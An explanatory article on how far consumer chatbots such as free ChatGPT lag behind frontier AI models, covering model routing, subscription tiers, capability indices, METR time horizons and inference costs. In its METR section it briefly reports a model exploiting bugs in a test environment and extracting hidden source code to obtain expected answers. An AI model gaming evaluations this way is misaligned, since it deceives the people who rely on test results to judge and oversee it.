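# How far consumer AI products reflect frontier AI capabilities

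## What consumer AI products and frontier models are

A consumer AI product is a mass-market service built around one or more AI models. Examples include chatbot apps such as ChatGPT and Gemini, the assistants in phones, and the AI answers above search results. A frontier model is one whose capability is at or near the highest measured at a given date. Consumer products don't always use frontier models. A company may put its strongest model in its app, sell it only to subscribers, or keep it for its own staff, and it may serve most users a much smaller model.

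The models discussed here are large language models. Each consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well and answers usefully. Running the finished model to produce an answer is called inference. The computer uses the parameters to calculate, from the text so far, a probability for every possible next token (a unit of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word). It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A larger model needs more computation for each token, and a longer task needs more tokens. Much of the difference between a free chatbot and a frontier system comes from these two factors.

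### From question to answer

When a user asks a chatbot app a question, the app also sends the model the earlier conversation, any attached files and perhaps some saved notes about the user. It puts a system prompt before all this, which is a block of instructions from the company that most users never see. The system prompt typically gives the date, sets the tone, lists the available tools and rules out certain topics.

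Many products use a router, software that decides which model answers a question or how much reasoning it uses. A question about bicycles looks easy, so the router may send it to a small, fast model. If the question is actually hard, a weak model answers it even though the same product includes a stronger one.

Before it answers, the chosen model may write reasoning tokens, which are working notes where it breaks up the problem, tries an approach and checks it. The app usually hides or shortens these notes. The reasoning effort setting controls how many reasoning tokens the model may write. The model's parameters don't contain current information such as this week's timetable, so the model needs a tool to look it up. It writes a search request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software runs the search and returns the results as text for the model to read. Engineers call this software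 the harness. It can also supply files, memory and a place to run code, and let the model retry after a failure. A safety filter may block the answer or hand the request to another model.

If the app gets the bicycle rule wrong, the search tool may have been off, the search may have found an old page, the router may have chosen badly, or the model may have misread a correct page. The user sees only a wrong answer under one brand name, and can't tell from it which part failed.

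A product also keeps its name when its parts change. ChatGPT opened in November 2022 on a model from the GPT-3.5 family. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 OpenAI added two new models to ChatGPT's version for professional work. Sol is for everyday jobs, while Astra is for larger projects and costs about five times as much per task on one coding test. Each has several reasoning settings. The name "Gemini" is more confusing still, since Google uses it for both its app and a family of models. Someone who says "I asked ChatGPT" therefore hasn't specified which model answered, how long it worked or what tools it had.

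### Four meanings of "what AI can do"

People who argue about what AI can do are often talking about different systems. Some mean the internal frontier, which consists of unreleased models stronger than the ones companies sell. Companies largely control what outsiders learn about these models. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to the developer Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Including unreleased models can also change estimates of how fast AI is progressing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump. With Anthropic's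 internal models included, METR estimates that the pace has roughly doubled.

Others mean the public frontier, the best that anyone can buy. In November 2026 this meant Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the index that *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) used to compare them. To get the best, a customer must subscribe to the right company's service and choose the right model and a high reasoning setting.

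In everyday talk, "consumer AI" usually means what most people use, which is the default model that answers when the user changes nothing. For a company that wants AI in every search, phone and customer-service window, it means models cheap enough to run everywhere, which again points to smaller ones.

The claim that "AI can do a day's programming" may be true of the public frontier but false of the model in a phone. Someone who has seen a free app make mistakes may doubt a laboratory's result, while someone who has read about that result may trust the app too much. Measuring the gap between these systems requires a measure that covers all of them, and two are in wide use.

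### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. To address this, Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which by mid-2026 combined 41 benchmarks into a single score, according to its account of the method.

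Models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that were tested on more than one. Suppose the models of 2023 were tested only on benchmark A and those of 2026 only on benchmark C. If some models from the years between were tested on A and B, and others on B and C, their results show how much harder B is than A, and C than B. All the benchmarks and models can then be placed on one scale, where a model earns a higher score by doing better on harder benchmarks.

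An S-shaped logistic curve connects a model's place on the scale with its result on a given test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ECI, D is the ECI at which a model would score 50%, and a is the steepness of the curve. Epoch AI publishes such a curve for each benchmark because an ECI value is abstract on its own. Where the curve is steep, models that differ by only a few ECI points can go from failing most of a test to passing most of it.

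The size of a point is a convention. Epoch AI pins Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, of August 2025, at 150. It makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. What does carry meaning is the distance between models, and the easiest way to grasp a distance is to ask how long the frontier took to cover it. Epoch AI fitted straight lines through the models that held the record on the day of their release. Since the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. The earlier line, for models that do not reason before answering, rose by 6. Hence a rule for converting a gap into a capability lag:

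lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points per year

At 14 points a year, seven points make six months. At the older pace of 6, the same seven points would have made fourteen.

Instead of dividing, one can look up when the public frontier first reached a given score. The table shows the results of both methods for four models in Epoch AI's data, and the results agree to within about three months.

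| Model and release | ECI | Best public model at that time | Lag by division | Lag by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | 156.2 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5 months | 5 months (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, July 2026 | 145.2 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 15 months | 15 months (o3) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 143.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 16 months | 13 months (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
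| Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | 142.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 14 months | 16 months (o1) |

GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Pro came out within two weeks of each other, but the gap in capability between them is equivalent to more than a year of frontier progress. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on the same day as Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scores nine points higher. So when someone says they "tried GPT-5.5" or "tried Gemini", we learn very little about how capable a model they used.

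These lags are rough enough that one of a month or two may be noise, but not one of a year. GPT-5.6 Luna's score has a 90% interval of 153.8 to 158.6, or about two months either way. The rate at which scores rise is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, which placed the change of pace in April 2024, Epoch AI estimated a rise of 15 points a year after that date, with an interval of 13 to 18. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At 13 to 18 points a year, a seven-point gap equals a lag of between just under five months and six and a half months.

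Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, one on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. Benchmark scores might rank models correctly and still distort how much better one is than another. This objection is a serious problem for claims that progress is speeding up. It matters less for a lag calculated from dates, which requires only the ranking. But it is still a reason not to treat six months in 2024 and six months in 2026 as equal amounts of progress.

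Epoch AI acknowledges that the single factor behind the index is hard to interpret, and a high score does not guarantee good work in a job. When Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the index, but Astra scored 17 percentage points lower than Fable on those tasks. The index also measures models rather than products. Many of its scores come from generous settings, such as GPT-5 on "high" effort. An app that runs the same model with less effort may well do worse, in which case the product's lag behind the frontier is longer than the index suggests.

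### METR's time horizon

The other yardstick is the length of the tasks a model can finish, measured by the time a skilled human needs to do them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times people with relevant expertise as they do them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

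*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. This means the models failed half the time on tasks that take a human 27 hours, though a model may finish such a task much sooner. Horizons for 80% success are considerably shorter.

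The doubling time turns a lag into a ratio of task lengths:

ratio = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

A lag of six months is 1.7 doublings, or about a threefold difference in task length. A lag of twelve months is 3.3 doublings, or about tenfold. If the frontier stands at 27 hours, a model six months behind would manage tasks of eight or nine hours, and a model a year behind would manage tasks of less than three hours. The time horizon and ECI measures are roughly consistent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months.

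The horizons are much less certain than the single figures suggest. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed humans on only five of them and estimated the rest. That revision alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in both directions. Cheating also makes horizons harder to estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the model's result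 depended heavily on how the evaluators treated such attempts.

For measuring a lag, the doubling time matters more than the number of hours, and it seems less sensitive to error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human task times. A systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a 10% error, a twelve-month lag would mean a ratio of between eight and thirteen between the time horizons. The doubling time could still be off if METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, a bias the check could not address. The rate also holds only for recent years. METR found that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that pace a twelve-month lag would mean a ratio of little more than three.

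There is more disagreement about how closely the tasks resemble ordinary work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that many are too unrealistic to support conclusions about jobs, drawing partly on METR's own list of how they differ from such work: software scores the answers, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Models do appear weaker where success is harder to check. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

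OpenAI's internal records support the same conclusion. In its *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests that agents succeed half the time on tasks of about two hours, far short of 27 hours. Part of the gap may come from METR's use of times for generally skilled programmers. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster, which would reduce 27 hours to just under three. But for 80% success, Naam finds a gap of more than thirtyfold between OpenAI's records and the horizon predicted from ECI scores, which a tenfold difference in human speed would not fully explain.

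## Which model answers a free user

Most people who use a chatbot don't pay for it. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and in December 2026 OpenAI disclosed that over 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is about 8%, including business accounts. Even fewer can use OpenAI's better chat models, because Go, the cheapest paid plan, comes with the same model as a free account. So for roughly nine in ten users, what ChatGPT can do depends on which model OpenAI has made the free default.

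### What each ChatGPT plan includes

OpenAI sells models of several sizes under one version number. Luna is the smallest and cheapest, Terra is in the middle, and Sol is stronger. Astra has ranked above Sol since September 2026. Astra seems to cost much more to run than Luna. OpenAI estimates that a $20 subscriber using its tools for professional work and programming can send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna.

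The table is current as of early December 2026. It is based on OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The price of Go comes from Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026).

| Plan and monthly price | Model in ordinary chat | Extra reasoning | Voice model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-6 Luna | One "Think" button, also on Luna | Mini version |
| Go, $8 | GPT-6 Luna | One "Think" button, also on Luna | Mini version, up to 3 hours a day |
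| Plus, $20 | GPT-6.2, a version of Sol | Medium and High | Full version, up to 3 hours a day |
| Pro, $100 or $200 | GPT-6.2, a version of Sol | Medium, High and Extra High, plus GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra | Full version, 15 hours a day or unlimited |

Some of these differences aren't visible in the version numbers. When GPT-6 reached the chat app in October, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) reported the news accurately, but Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, while everyone else got GPT-6 Sol. The menu for subscribers lists GPT-6 Sol simply as "GPT-6".

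The free plan now also lags in version number. On 23 November, six days after bringing GPT-6.2 to its professional tools, OpenAI began adding a version of GPT-6.2 for everyday conversation to the main chat, but only for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. Free and Go users stay on GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI hasn't said when they will get GPT-6.2, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2*.

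OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about which model free users get by default. In early December its help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August, but it also described the August switch as still under way, so the passage is probably out of date. The release notes for 7 October list GPT-6 Luna instead, which matches the Ukrainian report from late November.

Text conversations on a free account have no fixed limit, apart from safeguards against abuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists separate limits for file uploads, image creation, voice and data analysis. The Think button doesn't use up an allowance unless the question also involves files or other tools. Before August 2026, free users could run out of messages to the default model, GPT-5.5 Instant. From July, ChatGPT switched users who ran out to GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, a weaker model that didn't appear in the model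 menu, so some of the answers free users got that summer didn't come from the default model.

Free accounts also have a smaller context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI set it at 16,000 tokens on the free plan, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro. Sixteen thousand tokens is about 12,000 English words, and the model's replies count toward the limit. If a free user pasted in a long report and the chatbot missed something in the middle, the text may not have fitted in the window. A Pro subscriber could have got a better answer from the same model.

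Besides a stronger model, subscribers mainly gain the ability to hand over longer jobs. Plus includes GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT Work, an agent that produces finished documents and spreadsheets, and in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Since December, Plus has also included "dots", agents that stay on all the time and act without a prompt. But Plus subscribers can't select Astra in the chat window, so someone who pays $20 a month and uses only the chat is still not using OpenAI's best public model. OpenAI's help page lists GPT-5.6 Terra for free users of Codex, so a free account may get a larger model for programming than for conversation.

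Other companies also reserve their strongest models for paying customers. When GPT-5.5 Instant became free for everyone in May 2026, NDTV contrasted it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which only paying users could access. Microsoft has put GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol into Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, according to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. Those products are for office work and programming, so their use of GPT-6.2 does not show which model answers in a free Copilot assistant.

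### How OpenAI introduced and withdrew the router

For a few months in 2025, ChatGPT automatically chose when to use a reasoning model for free users' questions.

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users picked a model from a menu, and very few free users picked one that reasoned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company hated the menu as much as its users did. On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and several reasoning models as the default. 9to5Mac describes GPT-5's defining feature as automatic routing, which let ChatGPT answer quickly or reason at length depending on the request.

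After the launch, some users suspected OpenAI of deceiving them, Fortune (2025) reported. Within days, the company brought back GPT-4o for paying users, raised usage limits and said it had fixed faults in the routing. Anand Chowdhary, who co-founded a company that sells AI software, told Fortune that routing "feels like magic" when it works and "feels broken" when it doesn't. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, suspected that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, but couldn't confirm it.

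The router got more people to use reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, Altman said use of these models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The fast model still served the great majority of free users.

On 11 December 2025, the day it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free and Go users. From then on they got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model of the new series, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. WIRED noticed the change in the release notes and reported it.

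Three explanations have been given for the change, each with different evidence. OpenAI said in its release note that the change was meant "to maximize choice", and told WIRED that feedback from free and Go users showed they preferred the ordinary chat. WIRED also cited an unnamed source familiar with the matter, who said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The third explanation is cost, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* and The Decoder both infer from the fact that reasoning models are more expensive to run. Neither attributes this explanation to anyone at OpenAI.

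OpenAI's later changes to GPT-5.2 Thinking give some support to the claim about waiting. On 10 January 2026, the company reduced how long the model worked on a question at the Standard and Light settings, saying that users preferred faster responses. It also reduced the Extended setting by mistake and didn't restore it until 4 February. For more than three weeks, subscribers who chose Extended got less reasoning than before under the same model name.

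Cost probably mattered too. In March 2026 OpenAI moved the Thinking option on free accounts to a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. In August it lifted the limits on text chats and on Think, but only when it made Luna the model for both. Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* notes that such limits reflect the cost of inference, though OpenAI didn't explain how it could now drop them. OpenAI seems to have been willing to give free users unlimited reasoning once a small model could do it, but still preferred not to make them wait for it by default.

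| From | Free default | How a free user got more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | The router decided |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | The router decided |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | By selecting "Thinking" |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | By selecting "Thinking", which ran on GPT-5.4 mini |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | By selecting a reasoning option |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | By pressing "Think", on the same model |
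| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | By pressing "Think", on the same model |

Both news reports on the router's removal raised safety concerns, because the router had been sending conversations with signs of mental distress to a reasoning model. But OpenAI had already written in its release notes on 3 October 2025 that GPT-5 Instant now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, and that ChatGPT would send them to Instant instead. If OpenAI's assessment of Instant was right, the safety argument for keeping the router was weaker by December than the reports suggest.

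Subscribers kept automatic switching for longer. OpenAI made it an optional setting in March 2026 and removed it for Plus and Pro on 14 September. Business customers can still use it, but everyone else now chooses between a quick answer and a considered one. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons. The Decoder doubted that more controls would help, because users had largely ignored the earlier choice of models.

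If free users press Think as rarely as they chose reasoning models before the router, fewer than one in a hundred use the button. The share may be higher, because a button beside the message box is easier to find than a menu entry. But a typical complaint about a free chatbot's mistake very likely concerns an answer the model gave without extended reasoning, when the user could have requested more reasoning with one tap.

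### Why voice assistants often run on weaker models

In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode used a less advanced model than its text chat, although people tend to assume that an AI they can talk to is the most advanced kind. When asked, the voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, and Willison concluded that it ran on a model from the time of GPT-4o. A model's account of itself isn't always reliable, but the date fits his conclusion. By April 2026 OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o from the text chat, and GPT-5.2, released there in December 2025, had knowledge up to August 2025. The voice mode's knowledge was therefore at least sixteen months older than the text chat's.

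Willison was responding to a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy observed that the free voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" in videos on Instagram, while OpenAI's most expensive programming model could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. He gave two reasons why AI had improved so much faster at programming. A computer can check whether code works, which makes it easy to reward a model for success during training, whereas writing is much harder to score. Programming is also worth more to business customers, so AI developers put more of their effort into it.

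Both reasons concern what the companies chose to improve, but voice models also have to respond quickly. In a text chat, a model can write reasoning tokens for half a minute while the user does something else. In a spoken conversation, a few seconds of silence feels like a dropped call, so the model has to start speaking almost at once, which is easier for a small model than a large one. A voice session also occupies the model for as long as the conversation lasts, which may be why OpenAI kept a limit on free voice chats when it removed the one on text chats in August.

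OpenAI replaced the old voice model on 8 July 2026. Paying users got GPT-Live-1, which can listen and speak at the same time, and free users got a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. In September OpenAI changed how the work is divided. The voice model keeps the conversation going and can call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it needs to search or think about a harder question. This avoids much of the problem with time, since the voice model can acknowledge the question while a stronger model works on it. GPT-Live-1.1, released on 15 October, added more short phrases for the voice model to say while it searches, and also has a mini version.

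Willison's description is therefore out of date, though the gap between free and paid voice remains. The user's plan determines which models the voice can use, and a free account has no access to Astra in the chat. OpenAI's September changes also moved Go subscribers from the full GPT-Live-1 to the mini version.

The AI answers above search results face similar constraints, especially volume. A chatbot runs only when someone asks it a question, while a search engine may generate an answer for someone who only wanted links. Each answer has to appear about as fast as the rest of the page, and the company has to pay for every one. These constraints favour a small model that summarises the pages found by the search with little or no reasoning. Such a model has little opportunity to detect that a page is wrong or a joke.

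### How far the free default lags behind

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free users in May 2026, was 13 to 16 months behind GPT-5.5 Pro, then the best public model. At the rate METR's time horizons have been doubling, a lag of that size would mean that GPT-5.5 Pro could complete tasks 12 to 22 times as long as GPT-5.5 Instant could.

In August, the switch to GPT-5.6 Luna cut the lag for free users to about five months. Luna scores more than 12 points higher on this index than the model it replaced, a gain equal to nearly eleven months of frontier progress. The Decoder described the change as more chats but a weaker model, which is true when Luna is compared with Sol, the model that subscribers got.

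OpenAI's own test of factual accuracy gave similar results. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, on financial, medical and legal questions, responses with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. By these figures, Luna gave faulty responses about a fifth more often than Sol, and GPT-5.5 Instant, the old free default, gave them more than two and a half times as often as Luna. For a free user asking about a tax rule, the August change of default to Luna therefore reduced the chance of a factual error much more than a further upgrade to Sol would have.

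However, the five-month figure probably understates the lag for most people who use the free chat. Many index scores come from settings that allow a lot of reasoning, so the figure fits users who press Think better than those who don't. The lag must be longer for those who don't, but the index has no separate score from which to calculate it. GPT-5.5 Instant was a model for quick answers, so its lag of more than a year was closer to what its users experienced. Part of the apparent improvement in August may come from this difference in how well the two figures match actual use.

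A default model also falls further behind the frontier the longer it stays in place. GPT-5.6 Luna was about level with GPT-5.3 Codex, which was at the frontier in February 2026, so it would have been ten months behind by December if OpenAI had kept it as the free default. GPT-6 Luna replaced it in October. If the newer model is at least as capable, ten months is an upper limit on the December lag for a free user who presses Think.

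OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 shows part of the difference between free and paid accounts in December. In the company's tests of the chat app, GPT-6.2 scored 71.7% on image understanding, against 47.4% for GPT-6, according to unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026). On especially difficult prompts, it followed the instructions 78.1% of the time, against 62.5%. On a web search test, with both models at the Extra High setting, the scores were 64.5% and 54.4%. The older model appears to be GPT-6 Sol, which subscribers had used until then. Free users have the smaller GPT-6 Luna, so their disadvantage is probably greater than these differences, especially when they photograph a label or a sign and ask what it means.

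In a safety comparison reported by РБК-Україна, GPT-6.2 followed OpenAI's policies 91% to 94% of the time in difficult conversations with teenagers, on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional dependence, compared with 77% to 80% for GPT-6. Teenagers on free accounts don't yet have GPT-6.2.

Even paying doesn't fully close the gap. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the median for comparable models is 44. But the firm tested the version OpenAI sells to software developers, at the maximum reasoning setting. unwire.hk notes that the result doesn't apply to the chat version, which OpenAI has adjusted for everyday conversation. Plus subscribers also can't set the chat version's reasoning above High.

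## What it costs to produce an answer

OpenAI gives free users unlimited text chats with GPT-6 Luna, but it limits how much even subscribers can use GPT-6 Astra. Every answer takes time on expensive chips, and a larger model needs more chips or more time. A fairly simple calculation gives the size of this cost and helps explain why free users get small models, short context windows and little reasoning.

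### Reading the whole model for every token

Large models run on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. Fast memory attached to each chip holds the model's parameters, also called weights. To produce a token, the chips move the weights from this memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Those circuits can hold only a small part of a large model at a time, so the chips have to read all the weights again for the next token.

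The chips also do about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so a step takes at least as long as the slower of them. One set of chips can also serve a batch, a group of users whose replies all advance by one token in the same step. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from these relationships:

memory time = bytes of weights ÷ bytes read per second

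compute time = 2 × parameters × users in the batch ÷ operations per second

time per step ≥ the larger of memory time and compute time

cost per token = hardware cost per second × time per step ÷ users in the batch

A dense model uses every parameter for every token. If it has 500 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the chips must read 500 gigabytes to produce each token for a single user. Eight chips rented at $4 an hour each might together read 64 terabytes and do 32 quadrillion operations a second. At that speed, each read takes 7.8 milliseconds, so the user gets 128 tokens a second. The hardware costs $32 an hour, or 0.89 cents a second, which comes to about $69 per million tokens. The arithmetic takes only 0.03 milliseconds per token, so the circuits that do it are idle more than 99% of the time.

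Adding users uses the idle circuits. The chips read the weights once and apply them to everyone's text, and no user's text affects another's answer.

| Users in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 ms | 128 | $69 |
| 10 | 7.8 ms | 128 | $6.94 |
| 100 | 7.8 ms | 128 | $0.69 |
| 250 | 7.8 ms | 128 | $0.28 |
| 500 | 15.6 ms | 64 | $0.28 |

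At 250 users the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Beyond that point, more users slow everyone down without making tokens any cheaper.

Real systems save less than this. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test by Zhuang and colleagues in which the cost fell by a factor of 2.6 when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. If reading the weights had been the only cost, it would have fallen sixfold. The test did not cover the range where the cost falls fastest, which is below about five simultaneous requests.

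Batching favours services with many users. A company with a popular chatbot can keep its batches full, while a company with few customers pays nearly the same rent for its hardware but produces far fewer tokens. Someone who runs a large model alone can't share the work of reading its weights from memory with other users, which is one reason people run much smaller models on home computers.

### What a longer conversation adds

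Users can share the weights but not their conversations. For every token of text so far, the model stores intermediate results that it will need again, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them at each step. Engineers call this store the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it contains. The chips have to read each user's cache along with the weights:

memory time = (bytes of weights + users × context tokens × bytes per context token) ÷ bytes read per second

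The cache's size per token depends on the model's design. Erdil gives about 360 kilobytes for Mistral Large 2 and about 60 for DeepSeek-V3. If the example model needs 100 kilobytes per token and 100 users share each step, 10,000 tokens of context per user raise the cost from $0.69 to $0.83 per million tokens. With 100,000 tokens each, the caches total a terabyte, twice the size of the model. The cost is then $2.08, and each user's speed falls from 128 tokens a second to 43.

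A bigger batch doesn't reduce the cost per user of reading the caches, because each new user adds another cache. For Mistral Large 2 with 100,000 tokens of context, Erdil calculates that reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens on H100 chips rented at $2 an hour. Once a batch has more than seven such users, the chips spend more time reading caches than reading the model.

This makes limiting the context window an obvious way to save money. In the example, filling the 16,000-token window that GPT-5.5 Instant had on the free plan would add 22 cents per million output tokens, while filling the 128,000-token window on Pro would add $1.78.

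Input costs less per token than output. The whole input is available at the start, so the model can process many input tokens in one pass, reading the weights once for all of them. It has to generate output one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Erdil estimates that input should cost about a third as much as output when the context is short. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so input is priced at a fifth of output.

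### What faster replies cost

A provider can speed up replies by putting fewer users in each batch. In the example with 100,000 tokens of context, cutting the batch from 100 users to 10 makes replies two and a half times as fast, from 43 to 107 tokens a second, but quadruples the cost per million tokens, from $2.08 to $8.33.

The provider can also spread the model over more chips, so that each reads a smaller share of the weights. But the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer, and even a tiny exchange can take tens of microseconds. In a model with 100 layers and four exchanges per layer, a delay of 10 microseconds per exchange adds four milliseconds to every token, which limits the model to 250 tokens a second however many chips the provider uses.

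Erdil built a fuller model of this tradeoff between speed and cost. It adds up the time spent reading memory, doing arithmetic and sending data between chips, then finds the batch size and number of chips that reach each speed most cheaply. The table gives results for H100 chips at $2 an hour, with short contexts. The top speed is for serving one user at a time, regardless of cost.

| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Users per batch | Top speed |
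|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 | 189 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 | 122 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 | 215 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $4.53 | 100 | 213 | 106 |

OpenAI never published GPT-4's design, so that row relies on an outside account from 2023. The speeds in the second column also depend on how much customers value speed. Erdil assumed that a token's value to a customer rises with a power of the speed at which it arrives, and found that a power of about three fitted the market in 2024. At that power, customers would pay up to eight times as much for tokens that came twice as fast. The table uses a power of four, which gives speed more weight.

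That preference makes sense for programmers waiting for an agent to finish, but much less sense for someone reading a recipe. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, about 10 tokens a second, roughly reading speed, was once considered fast enough for chat. A provider of free chat can therefore use larger batches and give slower replies than the table suggests, at least when the model isn't reasoning.

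In Erdil's model, the speed of a dense model is also roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its number of parameters. If a model with 8 billion parameters reaches 400 tokens a second, one with 70 billion should reach about 135, and one with 405 billion about 56. These figures matched what the leading providers achieved on Nvidia chips in 2024. In a simpler version of the model, leading providers' prices for two Llama models were less than twice the cost of renting the chips. The results describe well-run systems on older chips, so the comparisons between models are more useful today than the dollar amounts.

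In Erdil's model, doubling memory speed alone cuts the time per token by at most about 20% when contexts are short, because the delays between chips remain. Epoch AI now takes both memory and the links between chips into account when it rates hardware for inference. Its *Our latest work* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

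### What ten times the reasoning costs

Reasoning tokens cost as much to produce as the tokens the user sees. If the example model writes 1,000 reasoning tokens and then a 500-token answer, at $0.83 per million tokens, the answer costs an eighth of a cent and takes 14 seconds. With ten times as much reasoning, the total rises to 10,500 tokens, and the answer costs nearly nine-tenths of a cent and takes about 98 seconds. One user would hardly notice the extra expense, but over a billion answers it raises the total cost from $1.25 million to $8.75 million.

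At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, the same output would cost a customer 6 cents in the first case and 42 cents in the second.

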